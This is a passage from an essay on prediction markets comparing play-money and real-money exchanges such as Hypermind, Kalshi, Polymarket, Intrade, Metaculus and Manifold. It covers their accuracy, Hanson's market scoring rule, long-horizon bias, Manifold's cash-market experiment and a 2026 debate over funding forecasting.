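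Even that conclusion depends on how he scored markets with three or more outcomes. He treated each outcome as a separate yes-or-no question, so a long list of candidates automatically lowers the score, which makes the forecasts look better. Someone who knows nothing and gives each of eight candidates 12.5% gets 0.11, slightly better than Hypermind's overall score. The figures are comparable only if the rival samples contained as many long lists. Hypermind's two-outcome markets, which avoid this problem, averaged about 0.125 from opening to close. That is half of what a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, so the traders clearly had useful information.

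Calibration was close on all three exchanges, with average gaps of 1.8 points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. But 88% of Kalshi's 347,373 markets were priced between 45% and 50% at their midpoint. Most of these were short, recurring contracts close to coin tosses, on which an exchange can be well calibrated even if its traders know nothing about the outcomes.

In the last five weeks of the 2024 American presidential campaign, the exchanges with more money were less accurate than a smaller one. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets from that period and found that PredictIt, a smaller exchange that limits each trader's stake, did better than chance on 93% of its markets, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. Part of the gap came from the questions, since Polymarket in particular listed many unusual ones,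 such as whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that, after adjusting for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly but PredictIt stayed ahead, and busier markets were no more accurate than quiet ones.

In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a Kalshi spokesman objected that the right measure was calibration, on which he said his company was nearly perfect. He had a point about the percentages, because events priced at 60% should fail to happen 40% of the time. Clinton replied that accuracy was not really the point of the paper. He was more concerned that the exchanges priced the same event differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated, as if traders were reacting to each other more than to the news. Every exchange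 in the study used real money, so the study can't show how play money would have done, but it does cast doubt on the idea that more money always means a better forecast.

Manifold has had mixed results against real-money exchanges. It beat PredictIt on ten questions about the 2022 midterm elections. Just before the 2024 election, Manifold gave Donald Trump about a 50% chance and Polymarket about 60%, and Trump won. Manifold had a question on which of the two sites would be more accurate. After the election, the person judging it was leaning towards Polymarket, which had given Republicans higher odds in nearly every swing state.

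Neither election is strong evidence about play money in general. Races in the same election tend to swing together, so a site that leans slightly towards the winning party looks good on all of them at once. firstsigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* warned against reading too much into the 2022 scores. In Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander calculated that someone who was 90% sure before the 2024 election that the 50% forecast was better should still be 88% sure after Trump's victory, because the result was consistent with both forecasts.

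In 2025 an undergraduate described a better test on Manifold. The student planned to collect at least 150 pairs of identical questions on Manifold and Polymarket, leave out those whose outcomes were likely to be related, and compare prices a week before each was settled. The student would then repeatedly reverse the winner in each pair at random to see how often chance alone could produce a gap as large as the real one.

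### What money changes

Real money gives people a reason to do research. The French trader known as Théo, who bet tens of millions of dollars on Polymarket that Trump would win, commissioned his own polls, much as the laboratory in Hanson's neutrino story ran an experiment before betting. But traders do their research where there is money to win. About 90% of Kalshi's volume is on sport, and more than 80% of Polymarket's is on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). Their research is therefore of little help to someone who wants to know when there will be a cure for AIDS.

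Money also determines how much each trader's opinion counts. Before Théo arrived, Trump's chances were about 4 percentage points higher on Polymarket than on Metaculus, a forecasting site that doesn't use money. At the height of his buying, the gap was 13 points. Alexander asks in Astral Codex Ten whether Trump's true chances would have been lower if Théo had had half as much money to bet. Other traders could in theory have bet the price back down, but American users faced legal and technical obstacles, and few people will risk a large part of their savings on one election.

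Play money avoids this problem only if players have to earn their wealth by forecasting well. The Foresight Exchange gave everyone a weekly allowance, so longtime members had more to bet with even if they forecast badly. The ranking corrected for this, but the prices did not. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* makes a similar complaint about Manifold, where players can gain play money without making good forecasts. Rosenbloom and Notz thought real money had the advantage because bad traders run out of it and leave. Hypermind tries to get the same effect by refusing to refill players' accounts.

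If good players do accumulate wealth, a play-money market should improve with age. Gruca and colleagues tested this on HSX and found no significant improvement between 1999 and 2002. But the number of registered traders grew from 350,000 in 1999 to more than a million by May 2003, so newcomers may have offset any gains from experienced players' learning. Play money also makes a price cheaper to manipulate, as Bayesian Investor's *Manifold Markets* (2024) points out, which weakens Hanson's answer to concerns about manipulation.

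Play money with prizes is a compromise between play money and real money, because players can win something of value without risking their own money. NewsFutures let its richest players bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, and Hypermind has paid out €72,000 over twelve years. When only the top few win, however, a player who is far behind has good reason to gamble on long shots, which makes prices less accurate. Hypermind reduces this temptation by sharing its prizes in proportion to profits. Many players seem content with the standing that a large balance brings, and Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* describes play money as a reputation system in disguise.

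An exchange that holds other people's money needs legal permission and must guard against fraud and technical failure, which can cost far more than the trading software. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues point out that a company could hardly ask its employees to bet their own wages on its sales forecasts. For many questions, then, a play-money market is the only practical kind.

### The cost of waiting

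Questions that take years to settle are difficult for both play-money and real-money markets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a study by Page and Clemen (2013) of more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the real-money exchange Intrade. Prices were fairly well calibrated for events in the near future. For more distant events, unlikely outcomes were priced too high and likely ones too low, and Maresca puts the bias at 4.7 to 10.9 points.

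Prices drift towards 50% because the two sides of a bet tie up different amounts of money. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of coming true and takes two years to settle, while a bond pays 4% a year. If a YES coupon costs 18 cents, a buyer makes 2 cents on average, a return of 11%, which beats the bond. If YES costs 22 cents, a NO coupon costs 78 cents and is worth 80, a return of less than 3%, which is worse than the bond. Traders will therefore correct a price that is too low but leave one that is too high.

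Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on open bets, as Kalshi has done since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. Maresca tested the idea in simulated markets with language models as traders. Stretching the horizon from four days to two years biased prices by 0.72 points, much less than Page and Clemen had found. Interest restored about 83% of the lost accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%. Language models may trade more rationally than people, so the small bias is less persuasive than the evidence that interest leads traders to invest more.

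A certainty traded at only 93% on the Foresight Exchange, which shows that players are reluctant to tie up even play money in long-term bets. But a play-money site issues its own currency, so it can be generous with it. Manifold, for example, has tried lending players points against their long-term bets.

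## Intrade, Metaculus, Manifold and the forecasting community

John Delaney launched TradeSports, the Irish exchange used in the football comparison, in 2002. Its sister exchange, Intrade, took over politics and other non-sports questions. The Midas Oracle timeline ranked Intrade as the biggest betting exchange on the North American market, although such exchanges were illegal there. TradeSports closed at the end of 2008 and Intrade in 2013.

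### Intrade and TradeSports

Both exchanges used an order book, as the Calgary game did, but the company chose the contracts and ruled on them itself. In July 2006 this led to what Midas Oracle called the field's biggest scandal. TradeSports had a contract on whether North Korea would fire a missile beyond its own airspace by the end of the month. North Korea fired several, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. TradeSports decided it had no such confirmation and ruled against the traders who had bet on a launch. Players of the Calgary game could also lose on a technicality, but they were betting play money.

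There is no documented link between TradeSports and the Foresight Exchange. Midas Oracle calls Hanson the godfather of the Foresight Exchange and NewsFutures, but not of TradeSports. Betfair, a real-money betting exchange that opened in England in June 2000, is a more likely model for TradeSports.

Intrade was not much use for small, long-term bets. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, joined in 2010 with $200. He wanted to bet against unlikely events, such as an American attack on North Korea, but Intrade required so much collateral that four or five contracts would have tied up half his account. In January 2011 it replaced its trading fees with a charge of $5 a month. Gwern calculated that he would have to earn 30% a year to cover the charge, and he left.

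In November 2012 the CFTC sued Intrade for offering illegal options to Americans, and Intrade told its American customers to close their accounts. It stopped trading the following March, citing possible financial irregularities. Manifold Markets later said that the CFTC had shut Intrade down. The lawsuit ended Intrade's American business, but Intrade did not cite it as the reason for closing.

### Hanson's remedy for thin trading

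Hanson developed his best-known market maker for the Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon project to forecast political and military events. Two Democratic senators attacked the project on 28 July 2003, and the Pentagon quickly dropped it. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists the economist Justin Wolfers among the project's defenders who had argued that such forecasts needed real money. In autumn 2003, Wolfers and Servan-Schreiber worked together on the football comparison, which found no advantage for real money.

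Hanson's design is called a market scoring rule. A program sells YES and NO coupons to anyone at any time, and sets its charges by how many of each it has already sold. The usual version has the cost function

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of YES and NO coupons sold and b is a constant that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The current price of a YES coupon is

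p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. The price is 0.50 and C is 100 ln 2, or about 69. To raise the price to 0.75, a trader has to buy enough YES coupons to make e^(y/100) equal 3, which takes about 110. C is then 100 ln 4, or about 139, so the trader pays about 69, an average of 63 cents per coupon. The trader makes about 41 if the claim comes true and loses the 69 otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance is 75% expects to gain about 13 and has no reason to push the price further. Moving the price only from 0.50 to 0.51 takes four coupons and costs about 2.

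The sponsor's greatest possible loss is fixed in advance. A trader who moves the price from p to q and holds the coupons gains b ln(q/p) if the claim comes true and b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't (a negative gain is a loss). Adding up these amounts over a series of traders cancels the prices in between, so the sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last prices. For a market that opens at 0.50, the loss can't exceed b ln 2, about 69 when b is 100, however many people trade.

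The sponsor still has to choose b. With b at 10, the sponsor can lose at most 7, but buying 11 coupons moves the price to 0.75, so one careless player can swing the market. A larger b makes the price steadier but increases the sponsor's maximum loss.

Midas Oracle asked Ken Kittlitz why he had used a market scoring rule for a later project, the Washington Stock Exchange. He answered that such a rule helps to start a market and keep it going, and he gave the Foresight Exchange as an example of how thin trading can be without one. His version posted the market-making program's bids and offers in an ordinary order book, so players could trade with the program or with each other.

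By about 2008, most companies' internal markets and most public play-money exchanges used market scoring rules, according to the Midas Oracle timeline. Intrade kept its order book, and Kalshi and Polymarket use order books today. HSX had its own program, the Virtual Specialist, before Hanson devised his formula. Manifold adapted its market maker from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. It holds a pool of YES and NO coupons and sets prices so that a weighted product of the two quantities stays constant.

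### Consensus Point and markets in science

After the Calgary company failed, Kittlitz went back into business with David Perry at Consensus Point, which set up internal prediction markets for large firms. Clients used them to forecast sales, commodity prices and project completion dates. Kittlitz told Midas Oracle that many enquiries came from mid-level managers and researchers, and that the markets competed mainly with executives' own judgment. That must have made them hard to sell, since executives control the budget. He attributed public interest in prediction markets more to James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) than to the row over the Pentagon's market, and worried that overselling would turn the idea into another business fad.

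Kittlitz also helped test the use Hanson originally had in mind. In *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* (2009), Johan Almenberg, Kittlitz and Thomas Pfeiffer asked whether betting could work alongside scientific publication. A scientist who can profit from a discovery by betting on it might prefer to keep it secret, and published results might leave nothing to bet on. The researchers ran markets in which participants received information publicly, privately, or first privately and then publicly. An automated market maker subsidised the trading.

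Markets where information was private at first and later became public did as well as those where it was public throughout, and better than those where it stayed private. Participants in the first group could still profit from knowing something early. In Hanson's neutrino story, the laboratory likewise bets first and publishes afterwards. The experiment supports that part of his proposal, although its participants were given their clues and did not have to pay for research.

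Almenberg and Pfeiffer later worked with Anna Dreber and others on markets about whether published psychology findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. In the 2015 results, the market price was on the right side of 50% for 29 of 41 studies. *The power of prediction markets* (Mann, 2016) cites both this work and the 2009 experiment. Kittlitz is thus a documented link between the Foresight Exchange and research on scientific betting. The replication markets avoided the exchange's worst problem because the organisers knew somebody would soon repeat each study and settle the question.

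### Metaculus and prediction polls

In 2015 the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and their colleagues founded Metaculus, a prediction poll that is still running. Forecasters enter probabilities, and the site combines them and scores each forecaster when the answer is known. Like the Foresight Exchange, Metaculus has many questions about science and technology, some of which won't be answered for decades, and its users play for reputation. But its moderators decide which questions to publish. No known document from its founding mentions the exchange, so the similarities don't show that the exchange influenced it.

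A prediction poll doesn't require forecasters to tie up points in a long-term bet. In February 2022, Manifold's traders gave a wrestler with no political experience a 9% chance of becoming president. Scott Alexander calculated in Astral Codex Ten that a new player who bet their entire starting allowance of 1,000 points against him would lower the price only to 2%, and would make 35 points after two and a half years. On Metaculus, a forecaster could enter a very low probability without limiting their forecasts on other questions.

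The scoring caused other problems. On a question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, Alexander found a forecast that would earn 58 points if it did and 32 if it didn't. Metaculus rewarded people with points just for taking part, which helped to attract a crowd but favored quantity. In a hypothetical example he gave, a forecaster who spends an hour on one question earns 200 points, while one who spends the same hour answering 360 questions earns about 50 points for each, or 90 times as much in total. Metaculus has since replaced these points with separate scores for doing better than chance and doing better than other forecasters.

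The best evidence on how prediction polls compare with markets comes from a forecasting tournament that American intelligence funded. For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to an order-book market or to prediction polls to forecast 261 geopolitical questions. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But polls of forecasters working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined probabilities for miscalibration. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions.

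In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2022), Atanasov and colleagues found that a market scoring rule was more accurate than an order book, especially on questions that attracted little trading. Team polls and markets were about equally accurate, and with both methods small groups of proven forecasters beat larger crowds. The Foresight Exchange had used an order book for long-running questions with few traders, the conditions in which these results suggest an order book does worst. In 1994, however, neither Hanson's market scoring rule nor the evidence for it existed.

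### Manifold's return to play money

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett started Manifold in December 2021 with a grant from Alexander's blog. Anyone could write a question, bet play money called mana on it, and share it as easily as a Twitter poll. The question's author usually judged it too. In its launch post, Manifold Markets gave "Will my date with [X] go well?" as an example and admitted that a dishonest author could cheat the traders, who would have no recourse. The founders accepted this risk because strict rules limit a market to questions with an objective answer.

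Manifold is the closest of these platforms to the Foresight Exchange, as both use play money and let anyone propose a claim. But the exchange required an independent judge, and its volunteers and mailing-list members are unlikely to have approved a claim about a romantic date. Manifold's launch post says the founders had no background in prediction markets. It compares Manifold with Metaculus, Kalshi and PredictIt and does not mention the exchange.

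A debt to Hanson is easier to establish. In *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* (2024), Chen recalls being drawn in by "dreams of futarchy", Hanson's proposal that voters choose a society's goals and markets be used to choose the policies. He left that April, disappointed that Manifold's markets did not guide even its own decisions. He wrote that yes-or-no questions are laborious to word and that their answers contain too little information to guide decisions.

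Manifold was also failing as a business. In Manifold's *Why pivot*, Stephen Grugett explained that users had bought about $130,000 of mana in total, while the company was on track to donate more than $500,000, mostly from a grant, to charities that users chose. He argued that real money could save the company and bring in many more people. Manifold first cut mana to a tenth of its value, so that a dollar was worth 1,000 mana instead of 100. *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* (Thunberg 2024) urged users to donate their mana before the change took effect on 1 May. Grugett denied that the change was a devaluation but agreed that it was "bad vibes".

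The plan relied on American sweepstakes law. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), customers pay for points, receive sweepstakes tokens as a bonus, gamble the tokens and cash in their winnings. The cash markets opened in September 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*. Selected questions got a second market in a currency called sweepcash, alongside the original one in mana.

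In these cash markets, Manifold gave up much of what made it distinctive, and its rules became much more like Intrade's. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* reserved judging for staff and favored yes-or-no questions with clear criteria, broad appeal and early settlement dates. A question's author could still judge the play-money version.

The experiment ended within months. A notice on Manifold's *Will mifepristone become significantly restricted or illegal to prescribe for abortions* shows that staff settled its cash market at 21% on 12 February 2025, more than ten months before the deadline, while the mana market continued. Cash markets due to close before 3 March stayed open, and users had until 28 March to withdraw or donate their balances.

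In a letter to investors that March, Manifold's Grugett gave two reasons for the shutdown. American regulators had relaxed their restrictions on betting on elections and sport, which made the sweepstakes route less valuable and left Kalshi in a better position to benefit. More importantly, few people had used the cash markets, and having them made the site harder to understand. New users had signed up at a better rate since the shutdown. He now planned to earn money from recruitment advertising and company-sponsored forecasting tournaments.

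Manifold still uses play money, though by November 2026 its market *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* linked to an outside venue where people could make the same bet with real money. It has also expanded its lending. Under Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), players can borrow up to their whole net worth at 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year. These loans suit short bets, but they would not have corrected the wrestler's price, because a bet against a 9% chance earns at most 10% over the two and a half years, while interest would exceed 27%.

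### Betting as a discipline on belief

Eliezer Yudkowsky, like McFadzean and Kittlitz, belonged to the Extropian email list. He wrote alongside Hanson on Overcoming Bias from 2006 and in 2009 founded LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, a community devoted to reasoning more clearly. Hanson was therefore a direct source of the rationalists' interest in betting. The Foresight Exchange came out of the same circle, but there is little sign that the rationalists learned betting from it.

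Many in the forecasting community value betting because it makes people examine how confident they are. Gwern's page on prediction markets quotes a passage from Kant about a man who asserts something with complete confidence until somebody proposes a wager, and then discovers that he would risk one ducat on it but not ten. Gwern had learned something similar on the Iowa Electronic Markets, where he opened an account with $20 in 2003. He did well by betting that George W. Bush would be re-elected, then switched to Kerry in October 2004, when everyone around him expected Kerry to win. The mistake cost him $5 to $10. By the end of the 2008 election he had $38, and whenever he disagreed with a market he had got into the habit of asking what he knew that the other traders didn't, which was often nothing.

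On Intrade he bet against a Californian measure to legalise marijuana. He thought it had about a 30% chance of passing when the price was 49%. When the price rose to 76%, he reconsidered his estimate, but he could find no news to explain the rise, so he kept the bet. He closed it at 26% for a profit of about $26.

Gwern accepted that play-money markets such as HSX were about as accurate as real-money ones, but he ignored them because he wanted winnings he could spend. But he also recorded thousands of predictions on PredictionBook, a site that used no money, and thought this had improved his calibration. Keeping a public record of his predictions seems to have given him much of the discipline he wanted from betting.

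Alexander had been "really skeptical" of play money and reputation systems until Metaculus and Manifold changed his mind in 2022. He preferred Manifold in principle, because one player's profit there is another's loss, so a large profit shows that a player forecasts better than the others. Metaculus points mainly showed how much time a person had spent on the site, and nobody had ever asked him for his score before deciding whether to trust him. He conceded that Metaculus worked anyway, and suspected that Manifold kept working because everyone was having fun. By May 2024 he was less hopeful about forecasting as a whole. Manifold's user numbers were flat, and he had expected steady growth to win over journalists and officials.

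### The 2026 dispute over funding

Marcus Abramovich's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (April 2026) addressed effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors had, by his estimate, spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Abramovich had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket. He knew of hardly any case where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, while other causes could point to hens out of cages or lives saved from malaria. He thought that the money kept coming because forecasting had become part of the community's culture, and he argued that it was an enjoyable game that made its players feel productive.

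*Forecasting is not overrated* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, accepts that tens of millions more would probably be poorly spent but defends the early grants to Metaculus and Manifold. Tens of thousands of people consult those sites every day, far more than make forecasts on them. Abramovich had argued that if forecasts were useful, donors would pay for forecasts on important questions instead of more platforms. The reply compares paying for forecasts in this way to hiring encyclopedia writers instead of funding Wikipedia. It also says that the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, spent about $50 million over nearly a decade, or roughly $5 million a year, and has since closed its forecasting fund.

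Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied under Abramovich's post that much of the benefit is confidential. He wrote that his institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised American national security officials, but that he could not give details. He did cite a tournament on existential risk that had helped to inspire a Coefficient Giving programme for better tests of AI. Abramovich offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the rest, and pointed out that Rosenberg's job depended on the answer. Both points are fair, and readers without access to the confidential work cannot judge how large the benefit is.

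Rosenberg thought prediction markets gave people poor incentives to forecast distant or very unlikely events, discouraged traders from explaining their reasons, and had no good way of showing what effect a policy would have. His institute pays experts and experienced forecasters to answer such questions directly.

The commenters also argued about whether markets had improved public debate. One said they had cured the news media of forecasts like the 99% chance of winning that some gave Hillary Clinton in 2016. Another replied that PredictIt gave Clinton an 83% chance that October, while the statistician Nate Silver's model gave her 68% on the eve of the election, so the best of those forecasts had not come from a market.

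In the most concrete example of a decision, a commenter had used markets on nuclear war to set evacuation thresholds and choose emergency supplies for Lighthaven, a conference venue in California. Another commenter raised the old problem that a winning bet on nuclear war may be worthless, and guessed that if one city were destroyed, civilisation would collapse at least a quarter of the time. A true risk of 4% would then trade at about 3%. Abramovich found the Lighthaven example interesting, but it did not change his mind.
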